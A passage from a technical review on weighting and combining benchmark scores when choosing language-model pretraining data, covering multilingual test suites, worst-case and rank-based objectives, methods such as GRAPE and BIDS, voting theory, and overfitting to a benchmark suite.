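Both tests are also multiple-choice, so neither measures whether the model can write. Penedo and colleagues point out that a multilingual model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still reply in the wrong language when it writes its own answer. A developer who relied on C-Eval alone could choose data that improves exam knowledge in Chinese and miss a decline in the model's written Chinese.

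Parallel tests, which ask the same questions in every language, solve part of the problem. MGSM is a parallel test of arithmetic, and Belebele is one of reading comprehension in 122 language variants. Because the questions match, a difference in scores can't come from a difference in subject, so parallel tests are much better than unrelated ones for checking whether scores or improvements are equal across languages.

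Penedo and colleagues found that many non-English tests are machine translations, some with English words left in the questions. A bad translation makes a question harder in that language only, so the gap in scores between two languages reflects translation errors as well as the model's own errors. Under the worst-off rule, the language with the worst translation could determine the training data.

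Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. MMLU has a section on American history, so a model can score higher on its Telugu version by knowing American history. It has no section on the history of the places where people speak Telugu. This is a more serious problem when the benchmark is used to select data, because documents translated from English could raise the score more than documents that Telugu speakers wrote for each other. Huang and colleagues collected Chinese exams for C-Eval to avoid this problem, but C-Eval scores are harder to compare with scores on an English test. It seems best to choose the data using tests written in the language, and to use parallel tests to check whether one language is falling behind.

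### How FineWeb2 built a suite for nine languages

FineWeb2 had to compare many ways of filtering web text, so it needed tests that could give useful results with small models. It trained a separate model with 1.46 billion parameters for each of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. It kept 84 of 197 candidate tests.

A test had to meet three conditions. Scores had to rise during training, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between training step and score. The mean score had to be at least 20 times the standard deviation across four models that differed only in random seeds and data samples. The best model had to beat chance by at least three standard deviations. The developers relaxed the second condition, on noise, for tests with free-form answers because they wanted at least one such test in each language.

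These conditions remove tests that are unstable or too hard, but they don't ensure that a test's scores differ between good and bad data. If every model scores about 50% with little noise, the test passes the noise condition even when the data makes no difference. The developers also measured whether models kept the same order from one checkpoint to the next, which is closer to what data selection needs, but they found no reliable threshold and did not use this measure to choose tests. The Turkish version of Belebele stayed in the suite with a value of 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

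To combine the tests, Penedo and colleagues convert each score to accuracy above chance, counting anything below chance as zero. They sort the tests into reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, average within each category, and then average the categories. To compare filtering methods, they rank them in each language and average the ranks, so each language counts equally however many tests it has.

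In the next table, the third column gives the weight each language would have had in a plain average of all 84 tests. The last column gives the largest weight any single test has within its language under averaging by category.

| Language | Tests kept | Weight in a plain average | Largest weight of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15 | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Chinese | 15 | 17.9% | 8.3% |
| Russian | 12 | 14.3% | 12.5% |
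| French | 8 | 9.5% | 25% |
| Hindi | 8 | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Turkish | 8 | 9.5% | 25% |
| Swahili | 7 | 8.3% | 25% |
| Thai | 6 | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Telugu | 5 | 6.0% | 25% |

A plain average would have given Arabic three times the weight of Telugu because more Arabic tests passed. Averaging by language prevents that, but it gives each test a lot of influence in languages with few tests. Thai's only test of language understanding, a translation of HellaSwag, makes up a third of the Thai score.

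Alrashed and Orabona (2025) reused FineWeb2's setup in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* to judge new Arabic, Turkish and Hindi datasets. Their best Arabic dataset scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the strongest existing one. FineWeb2's choices about tests and categories therefore affect decisions about other datasets too.

### What happens to languages with few tests

A test on which every model is guessing only adds noise, so dropping it is good measurement practice. But when a language has few tests, dropping one can remove an ability from the objective. The final suite has no Thai test of commonsense reasoning, so that ability has a weight of zero in Thai and a quarter in the other eight languages. As a result, the Thai and Hindi averages don't measure quite the same thing, even though the procedure was the same.

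Requiring tests to meet the conditions can also create a vicious circle. A language with little training text produces weak models that score close to chance, so its tests fail the conditions. Without tests, nothing in the objective favours data that would improve the language. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script but could be evaluated in only 14 languages. The last five (German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese) were chosen partly because they had enough reliable tests.

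When a language has few tests, decisions based on them are also less reliable. Penedo and colleagues tried eight confidence thresholds for deciding whether a document is in Telugu. The best gave an aggregate score of 5.9%, and the thresholds on either side gave 5.3% and 5.4%. With five tests and one model per threshold, a difference of half a point could easily be chance.

When a test drops out, the developer can limit the damage by keeping the language's total weight the same and dividing it among the remaining tests. Where accuracy is at chance, the developer can instead use bits per byte to compare mixtures within that language. The developer can also test again later in training, since Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that tests they rejected may become informative for stronger models. None of these steps helps when the language has no test for an ability, so the developer would have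 to write one.

### The measured trade-off between German and English

FineWeb2's developers trained a separate model for each language, so the languages didn't compete for model capacity. In a multilingual model they do, and Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They mixed a limited pool of German text with unlimited English text in many different proportions. For each model size and pool size, they took the model with the lowest loss on German text and ran seven tests on it, in English and in German translation.

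The table compares a pool of 50 million German tokens with a pool of one billion. The last column applies the exchange-rate calculation to the scores to show how much weight German needs, with the rest on English, for the version with the larger pool to score higher.

| Parameters | German average | English average | German weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million | 37.2 → 38.6 | 43.7 → 39.7 | 0.74 |
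| 143 million | 37.3 → 39.7 | 44.9 → 42.6 | 0.49 |
| 192 million | 37.8 → 40.6 | 46.4 → 42.7 | 0.57 |
| 340 million | 38.2 → 41.8 | 48.9 → 47.0 | 0.35 |
| 539 million | 38.8 → 42.6 | 51.3 → 48.6 | 0.42 |

The smallest model lost nearly three English points for each German point it gained, and the largest lost about 0.7. With equal weights, this trade would lower the smallest model's overall score and raise the largest model's. If the languages were weighted by number of speakers, it would lower the score at every size, because English has roughly ten times as many speakers as German, which puts German's weight near 0.1. The same weights can thus favour different data for a proxy model and for the larger model it stands in for.

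These figures probably overstate how much English performance has to drop to improve German. Sedova and colleagues chose each version by its German loss alone, which amounts to giving English a weight of zero. A slightly smaller share of German might have kept most of the German gain and avoided much of the drop in English. The averages are also less informative than they look, because scores on two of the seven tests, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, stayed close to chance in both languages. LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accounts for about half of the smallest model's German gain.

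The experiments also show that a high weight can achieve little when text is scarce. With 50 million German tokens available, the 539-million-parameter model reached its lowest German loss when German made up only 1.9% of the mixture, which meant repeating the whole pool about 20 times. With more German, the model overfit to the repeated text. Even if the objective had measured only German, the best mixture would therefore have been 98% English. For a language with so little text, collecting more is likely to help more than raising its weight.

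### When languages hardly compete

Other experiments found a milder trade-off. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the average loss in the other languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40% of the text, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, it could make up 60% of the text without harming the other languages.

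This is compatible with the German results. Foroutan and colleagues had far more non-English text and larger models, and they reported an average over languages, which could hide a decline in one of them. Their results suggest that exact language weights matter little as long as every language has plenty of data and the shares stay in the flat part of the curve. The training budget also grew in the second experiment, so it doesn't show that adding English leaves other languages unharmed when the budget is fixed.

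They also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40% of the text. When the other languages had their natural shares, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, which gives small languages more than their natural share, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. Temperature sampling usually has the same form as the formula of Blasi and colleagues, with amounts of text in place of numbers of speakers. The temperature of 3.3 that Foroutan and colleagues used in their 30-language experiments corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3, which turns amounts of text in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1 into shares of about 4 to 2 to 1. But temperature sampling balances the data rather than the objective, and equal shares of text don't guarantee equal scores.

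*ATLAS* (2025) separates two reasons why adding languages might hurt. Its formula for the loss in one language contains the terms

A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N is the size of the model and D is the amount of data. The other letters are fitted constants. A positive φ means that more languages need a larger model. A negative ψ means that the languages help each other, so each needs less data of its own. A developer who sees one language decline after adding others can use this distinction to decide whether a larger model or more text is the better remedy.

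A language's weight in the objective may not correspond closely to its share of the data, because training on one language can improve performance in another. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of Slavic languages together with a large share of English, Russian or both. Up to a share of 50%, English helped the smaller languages about as much as Russian did, and a combination of the two worked best. A higher weight on Ukrainian or Czech could therefore lead the search to add English and Russian text.

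## Worst-case, rank-based and adaptive alternatives to a fixed average

Sometimes no choice of weights selects the mixture a developer wants. Suppose three mixtures score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two tests. With a weight of w on the first test and 1 − w on the second, their averages are 0.1 + 0.8w, 0.9 − 0.8w and 0.45. One of the first two averages is always at least 0.5, so the third mixture never has the highest average, even though it is the only one without a very low score. Maximising the lowest score, which Choudhury and Deshpande proposed for languages, selects the third mixture because its lowest score is 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the other two.

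### When weighted averages miss balanced mixtures

The mixtures worth considering, called the Pareto front, are those that no other mixture matches or beats on every test. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that a weighted sum can find only the parts of the front that bulge outwards when the scores are plotted. The mixture with scores of 0.45 lies in a dent between the other two. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for small linear models that share parameters between tasks. In the most constrained case, weighted sums find the models that are best at one task and miss the balanced ones.

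Neither paper is about data mixtures. Whether a mixture's front has dents depends on how scores respond to data. In the earlier example with two sources, where scores rise with the square root of the share, the front is a quarter of an ellipse. It bulges outwards everywhere, so every point on it is optimal for some set of weights. A dent can appear when a score stays near chance until the model has trained on enough relevant text and then climbs steeply, because an even split of the data may leave the model below that threshold on both tests. This is more likely with accuracy than with bits per byte, which usually changes more smoothly.

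The same example shows that the worst-case rule can lower one score by much more than it raises another. The first benchmark was three times as responsive as the second, and equal weights led to scores of 56.9% and 6.3%. Maximising the lower score puts 90% of the data into the source for the less responsive benchmark and gives 19.0% on both, so the first score falls by 38 points and the second rises by 13. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would produce the same mixture. Using the worst-case rule here is therefore equivalent to choosing those weights, which many developers would reject if they saw them.

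There are rules between the two extremes. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use the power mean to measure how well a decision serves a group of voters. With benchmark scores s_b and weights w_b, it is

M_p = (Σ_b w_b · s_b^p)^(1/p)

The number p plays the same role as β in Decancq and Lugo's exchange-rate formula. The table gives the results for equal weights.

| p | Name | Scores 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores 0.45 and 0.45 |
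|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The balanced mixture ranks first for any p below about 0.74, so a developer can select it without using the minimum. With the geometric mean, at scores of 0.9 and 0.1, one point on the weaker test offsets nine on the stronger one. Multiplying all of one test's scores by a constant doesn't change the geometric mean's ranking, but subtracting the chance level does. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

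A clear advantage of the minimum over the average is that eighteen versions of a test with the same score affect it no more than one version does. But a single unusual test can determine the result. For the Balanced objective, CAMEL's mixture has a higher average than SODM's, but both score lowest on MATH, where SODM's does better, so the worst-case rule would select SODM's. That would be right if MATH measured the most neglected ability, but the low scores may only reflect the difficulty of its questions.

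### How GRAPE changes the weights during training

One way to allow for difficulty is to compare how fast the tasks improve instead of how high they score. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, do this while the model is training, so both the weights and the mixture change as it learns. For each task n, they measure the rate of improvement over one training step:

r_n = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

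A task whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 improves by 2.5%, and one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.94 improves by 3%. The first task has the larger absolute drop but counts as the slower to improve. When Fan and colleagues did not divide the drop by the loss, the method favoured easier tasks.

The aim is to find the source weights α, the shares of training text from each source, that make the slowest task improve as fast as possible:

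max over α of min over z of Σ_n z_n · E[r_n]

Here z is a set of task weights that sum to one, and E[r_n] is the expected rate of improvement. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so putting all the weight on the slowest task gives the inner minimum. The full formula also penalises large changes in z and α to stop the weights from jumping from one task to another.

GRAPE starts with equal weights for tasks and for sources and repeats three steps:

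1. The model trains on text drawn according to the current source weights.
2. The algorithm estimates each task's rate of improvement. It compares gradients, which describe how a loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If the gradient of the training text points the same way as the gradient of a task, training is helping that task. The algorithm multiplies each task weight by exp(−k · progress), where k is a constant, and rescales the weights to sum to one.
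3. The algorithm compares each source's gradient with the gradients of the tasks, using the new task weights. Sources that help the heavily weighted tasks get a larger share.

Suppose two tasks start with equal weights and improve at rates of 0.03 and 0.01. With k = 50, one update changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, and a second update at the same rates changes them to 0.12 and 0.88. In the experiments, updates took place every 100 training steps and added about 15% to the gradient computations with seven sources and six tasks.

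The first experiment used six reasoning tasks, including SciQ (science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and LogiQA (logic questions), and a corpus of 20 topic clusters. The most informative comparison is with DoGE, an earlier method that also uses gradients to adjust source weights but keeps the task weights equal. The table gives accuracies for 0.7-billion-parameter models trained on 7.8 billion tokens.

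| Task | Equal source shares | DoGE | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 28.07 | 29.61 | 28.92 |
| ARC-Easy | 52.99 | 57.58 | 55.60 |
| LogiQA | 28.57 | 25.96 | 28.58 |
| PIQA | 62.73 | 61.70 | 65.56 |
| SciQ | 84.00 | 86.40 | 84.50 |
| HellaSwag | 32.33 | 31.05 | 34.19 |
| Average | 48.11 | 48.72 | 49.56 |

DoGE made larger gains than GRAPE on three tasks but did worse than equal shares on the other three. GRAPE did at least as well as equal shares on all six, although its gain on LogiQA was only 0.01 points. With 125 million parameters, the averages were 40.89 for equal shares, 42.45 for DoGE and 44.16 for GRAPE. On LogiQA, however, GRAPE scored slightly lower than equal shares, at 27.65 against 27.96. Equalising progress in loss doesn't necessarily equalise progress in accuracy. LogiQA had a low task weight for most of the larger model's training, so its loss must have been falling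 reasonably fast, yet its accuracy barely benefited.

The second experiment used training text in English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Italian to target eight other languages: Turkish, Danish, Catalan, Polish, Romanian, Portuguese, Dutch and Ukrainian. Fan and colleagues treat these eight as low-resource languages, though several have plenty of text. GRAPE reached a lower loss than equal shares or DoGE did on all eight, and the paper reports that it sped up learning by at least 60%. Two methods that fix the mixture before training were less consistent. RegMix helped slightly with Catalan, Portuguese, Ukrainian and Polish but did worse on Dutch and Danish, and CRISP helped only with Turkish. When GRAPE gave high weights to Ukrainian and Romanian early in training, it also used larger shares of Russian, which is related to Ukrainian, and Italian, which is related to Romanian.

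These results are weaker evidence for the worst-case rule than they seem, because part of GRAPE's advantage may come from a better search rather than a better objective. Across 12 other sets of tasks, GRAPE also had a lower *average* loss than DoGE. If DoGE had found the best mixture for equally weighted tasks, no other rule could have beaten it by much on that average. On one of the sets, DoGE's average loss was 4.94, compared with 4.01 for equal source shares, so it was far from the best mixture. Separating the effects of search and objective would require a method that reliably optimises the plain average.

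### When a task cannot improve

A task may improve slowly because the model has seen too little relevant text, or because the task's answers are noisy and no data would help. A worst-case rule treats both cases the same way, so it may select data for a task that can't improve instead of for tasks that can.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example of choosing a single number to predict two sources. The first source always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal chance, so no prediction for it can have an average squared error below 0.25.

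| Prediction | Error on the first source | Error on the noisy source | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule selects 0.6, because the noisy source has the larger error under either prediction. This lowers the error on the noisy source by 0.03 but raises it on the other source by 0.21. Minimising the worst regret avoids this trade-off and selects 0.3. Regret is the error on a source minus the lowest error that any available option has on that source.

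*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to methods that give more weight to tasks with higher losses. If some of a task's labels are wrong, its loss stays high and the method keeps raising its weight, to the detriment of the other tasks. The paper instead weights tasks by their excess risk, the loss above the best attainable level. Because that level is unknown, the excess risk is estimated from the gradients. In the paper's experiments with noisy labels, this worked better than the existing methods.

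GRAPE divides each task's rate of improvement by its current loss. If a task's loss can fall no further, this rate is zero whatever the loss is, so the task's weight keeps rising. If no source helps with that task, the other tasks still determine the mixture, but it changes more slowly. The harm is greater if one source helps very slightly, because the algorithm may then add a lot of that source for almost no gain.

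The experiments contain hints of this but no clear failure. Turkish, which is unrelated to any of the six source languages, kept a high weight for much of the run, and GRAPE responded by adding German and French data. The other seven languages still did better than under the baselines. In the reasoning experiment, the weight ended up concentrated on a single difficult task for the larger model but spread over several for the smaller one. *ADAPT* (2025) learns a mixture for instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) from a smoothed worst-case objective. It includes a term that favours an even spread, without which the mixture concentrated on a few tasks.

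Developers who choose a mixture in advance can calculate regret with little compute. They can use a separate regression for each benchmark to find the best predicted score on that benchmark alone, then measure how far each candidate mixture falls short of it. But minimizing the worst regret can also lead to a bad choice. In a second example from Agarwal and Zhang, one option has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two tests, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.4. A third option has losses of 0 and 1, so the best attainable losses are 0 and 0.4. The first option has a worst regret of 0.50 and the second 0.51, so the regret rule selects the first, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower on the first test and 0.5 higher on the second. The plain worst-case rule selects the second option, which Agarwal and Zhang consider "arguably the right choice".

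### Choosing examples for the least-served ability

Balance across tasks can also guide which individual training examples are chosen. Some methods estimate each example's influence, meaning how much training on it would help the model with a particular test question. One such method, LESS, averages an example's influence over the questions in each task, takes the highest of these averages as the example's score, and keeps the examples with the highest scores.

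In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that influence scores differ widely in scale between tasks. Scores for MMLU were unusually high, so LESS chose many examples for their apparent benefit to MMLU. When each used a tenth of the data, the model trained on LESS's selection did no better on MMLU than one trained on randomly chosen examples (64.7% against 64.9%).

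Their alternative, BIDS, first standardises the influence scores for each question by subtracting the mean over all training examples and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the candidate whose score for any single question most exceeds the already chosen examples' average for that question.

Suppose the chosen examples have average influences of 1.0 and 0.2 on two questions. Candidate X has influences of 1.5 and 0.3, and candidate Y has 0.4 and 1.0. X exceeds the average by at most 0.5 and Y by at most 0.8, so BIDS adds Y, although X has the higher total influence. The "least-served" ability is therefore the one that the chosen examples help least, which may not be the one with the lowest score.

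The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GSM-Plus is a variant of GSM8K, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The first three columns show results after one pass over 15% of the data, and the fourth shows results after four passes over the same BIDS selection.

| Test | Random | LESS | BIDS | BIDS, four passes | All data, one pass |
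|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.7 | 46.5 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| MBPP | 51.9 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| BBH | 65.2 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| MMLU | 65.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| GSM-Plus | 45.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 25.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| IFEval | 18.8 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| Average | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise that 15% of the data can beat the full dataset, and it does on the average score, where four passes over the full dataset gave 46.7. But the full dataset did better on five of the seven tests, and BIDS leads because of a 5.9-point gain on IFEval. Without IFEval, the full dataset would lead by 0.8 points, and random selection would lead the one-pass version of BIDS by 0.2. BIDS did roughly what a balancing method should do, raising the weakest score while slightly lowering some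 of the others. Whether the resulting model is better depends on the weight given to IFEval, which is one seventh in this average.

Both parts of the method contributed. Removing the step-by-step selection lowered the 15% average from 46.1 to 45.7, and removing standardisation as well lowered it to 45.0. Standardising can amplify noise in influence scores, as it can in benchmark scores.

### Benchmarks as voters

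Another option is to use only the order of the scores and ignore how far apart they are. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences into decisions, has many rules for combining rankings. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applies eight of them to benchmarks by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. In data selection, the candidates are data mixtures.

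The main argument for using ranks is that they don't require scores on different tests to be comparable. Switching from raw accuracy to accuracy above chance doubles the weight of a WinoGrande point in an average, but it doesn't change the order of the mixtures on WinoGrande, so a rank-based rule gives the same result.

The best-known rule is the Borda count. With n candidates, the top candidate on each task gets n − 1 points, the second gets n − 2, and so on down to zero. Suppose the mixtures rank A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two.

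| Mixture | Points from three tasks | Points from two tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

B wins. If the developer removes C, which finished last, A gets three points and B gets two, so A wins, even though the order of A and B on each task hasn't changed. Mean win rate, the share of rivals that a candidate beats on each task, averaged across tasks, gives the same ranking as the Borda count when there are no ties, so it has the same problem.

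Rofin and colleagues used real results from GLUE, a set of language tests, to measure how often adding a system to a ranking changes the order of two others. They started with two random systems and added others one at a time until all 30 were included. The order of the original two changed about eight times per run, on average, under the Borda count and about three times under the Copeland rule, which counts a system's head-to-head wins minus its losses. It never changed under the plain average.

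This matters more for data selection than for leaderboards, because the developer decides which mixtures to try. Adding several poor mixtures to a swarm could change which of the good ones wins. When the search covers thousands of hypothetical mixtures, the set of candidates is an arbitrary product of the search method. Ranks are better suited to comparing a few finished datasets. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) compares its filtering settings by their average rank over benchmarks and languages. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical vectors, ranks those models by Borda count.

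*HPLT 3.0* (2025) ranks four multilingual datasets by the average score, average rank and Borda count of models trained on them. All three rules put MADLAD-400 first and HPLT 3.0 second. HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb had similar scores, with HPLT 2.0 slightly ahead on average rank and FineWeb ahead on Borda count. The average rank compares each language's overall score, while the Borda count starts from the ranks on single tasks. The first two places are more credible because all three rules agree on them, but the order of the other two remains uncertain.

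There is also a mathematical argument for the Borda count. Armstrong and Mattei review proofs that the Borda winner has the highest expected average utility if only each voter's ranking is known and the underlying utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution. The Borda count is therefore a good estimate of the average for someone who can't see the scores. A developer can see them, so needs another reason to discard them, such as doubt about whether a point means the same thing on each test.

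### Arrow's theorem and a way around it

Comparing the candidates in pairs avoids the Borda count's problem. In the example, A beats B on three tasks out of five and would still do so without C. But pairwise majorities can form a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found one among three models on MMLU's formal logic questions, with accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so the majorities give no consistent order. When they searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

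Arrow's theorem, proved in 1950, shows that no cleverer rule can avoid every such problem. With at least three candidates and two voters, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- No single voter always determines the result.

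The Borda count violates the second condition. Majority voting meets all three but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average uses more information than the rankings. However, the average depends on the scales of the scores.

*Beyond Arrow* gives up the requirement that the method work for every possible set of rankings. One sufficient structure is "single-peaked" rankings, where the candidates can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of voters and no ties, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking.

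Some choices of data could have this structure. Suppose the mixtures differ only in their share of code, and five benchmarks do best at shares of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, with scores falling steadily on either side. The 20% mixture then beats any other on a majority of the benchmarks, because a higher share does worse on the first three and a lower share does worse on the last three. But developers usually vary many shares at once, and such mixtures have no natural order along a line.

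Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. In 41% of the combinations, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. This share was 99% when the metrics were all versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the answer, and 33% when the metrics included running time or output length. Majority voting was consistent more often, in 94% of all single-subject cases, because single-peaked rankings are sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Most combinations contained few models, and larger ones were less likely to have single-peaked rankings. Trade-offs between benchmarks across data mixtures probably resemble the conflict between accuracy and speed more than the agreement between versions of accuracy.

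The researchers suggest first testing for the structure, then checking directly whether the majorities are consistent. If they aren't, the developer can look for a candidate that beats all the others. If there is none, the developer takes the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it, and chooses from that group according to the model's purpose.

### How many tests a developer must train on

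Rules also differ in how easy they are to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on directly to move each model to the top of a leaderboard. They used two leaderboards, one with 4,507 models and the 24 tasks of BBH, and one with 22 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. The table gives the median over the models.

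| Rule | BBH, of 24 tasks | MMLU, of 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median score | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. With an arithmetic mean, a rise from 30% to 100% on one task adds 70 points to the total, which offsets being seven points behind on ten other tasks. With mean win rate, a model gains on a task only by overtaking more rivals, so one that already beats 90% of them can gain at most 10 percentage points on that task.

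The medians describe a typical model, but the incentive to cheat is probably strongest near the top of the leaderboard. On MMLU, under the mean, 14% of the models could reach first place by training on five or fewer subjects, compared with 5% under mean win rate. On BBH, the figures were 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, which was the hardest of the three to manipulate. The paper also proves that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is computationally hard in general under mean win rate, but this gives little protection in practice because standard software solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards.

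Resistance to manipulation is only one consideration. HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU results, originally used mean win rate, but its 2025 leaderboard for general capabilities went back to the mean score. Its developers said they switched because win rates depend on which models are compared and react to small score differences.

The study supports only a limited conclusion for data selection. Even without deliberate cheating, optimising an average can favour large gains on a few responsive tests, and a rank-based objective would make such gains count for less. The study's numbers don't carry over, because changing the mixture moves many scores at once, some of them down, and rarely takes any to 100%. Each mixture would also be ranked against others from the same swarm, not against thousands of models of different sizes. And improvement on most of a suite is no evidence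 of improvement on anything outside it.

Ranks also have the opposite weakness. Suppose mixture P beats mixture Q by 0.1 points on 13 of 24 tests and loses by 10 points on the other 11. P wins under both pairwise majority and mean win rate, although Q's average is about 4.5 points higher and P's narrow wins could all be due to chance. Developers can reduce this problem by counting differences smaller than the sampling error as ties. P's 13 wins would then probably become ties, and Q would win.

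## How choosing data by a benchmark average overfits to the suite

A mixture can score higher on the suite without producing a better model for the developer's intended tasks, whatever rule combines the scores. This becomes more likely when the developer chooses mixtures by their scores.

### A gap between two gains

Overfitting to the suite is the difference between the gain on the targeted benchmarks and the gain on a wider population of tasks:

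gap = (A_new − A_old) − (P_new − P_old)

A is the weighted average score on the targeted benchmarks, and P is the average score on tasks from the population, on a similar scale. Overfitting is weak if A rises while P stays the same or rises much less, and strong if P falls as A rises.

The developer has to name the population of tasks, because a model can overfit with respect to one population and not another. Poolside's optimised mixture also improved scores on three coding tests outside the target, so there is no sign of overfitting if the population is programming tasks. If the population is everything people ask of a general assistant, the drops in commonsense scores point to the strong form of overfitting. Outsiders can tell deliberate specialisation from overfitting only if the developer said it wanted a coding model before it saw those drops.

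Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles, and used small proxy models to find the best mixture for MMLU, for HellaSwag or for both. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each mixture and tested it on nine benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to one trained on the same web pages in their natural proportions.

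| Mixture of | Chosen for | Targeted tests | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | HellaSwag | +2.6 | −0.8 |
| Topics | MMLU | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Topics and formats | HellaSwag | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Topics | Both | −0.1 | +2.8 |

The topic mixture for HellaSwag shows the strong form of overfitting. It also lowered a separate 22-task score from 26.1 to 24.0, even though HellaSwag is one of the 22 tasks. The topic mixture for MMLU shows the weak form. When the researchers also varied the formats, about half of the HellaSwag gain carried over. The topic mixture aimed at both tests missed its targets and improved the other tests, which is the opposite of overfitting. Each result comes from a single model, so the smallest changes may be noise.

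When test questions leak into the training data, the model can answer them from memory. This can look like overfitting to the suite, but overfitting can happen without any leak, so deleting leaked questions doesn't prevent it.

The other is saturation. If models already answer nearly all the questions in a held-out test, its score can hardly rise, so a real improvement will seem not to carry over. Saturation can distort other statistics too. *BenchScope* estimated how many separate abilities the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified distinguishes. The estimate fell by 28% as coding agents improved from solving 25% of the tasks to solving 66%. It didn't fall on 70 tasks where the spread of results had hardly changed, so the decline was at least partly a ceiling effect.

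### Correlated scores and general capability

Overfitting to a broad suite should arguably be rare, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This suggests a common factor, which could be called general capability. If every benchmark mostly measures that factor, any reasonable average will too, and the weights will hardly matter.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran 24 benchmarks on 61 models, and the first principal component accounted for 70% of the variance in the scores. *BenchScope* found positive correlations between all 15 pairs of benchmarks on a leaderboard with six benchmarks and 4,576 models.

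But part of this agreement comes from differences in size, which the candidates in data selection usually don't have. Suppose that a model's scores on two tests are s + d and s − d, where s is the effect of size and d is the effect of moving training data from the second test's subject to the first's. If s and d are independent, the correlation between the scores is

(V_s − V_d) / (V_s + V_d)

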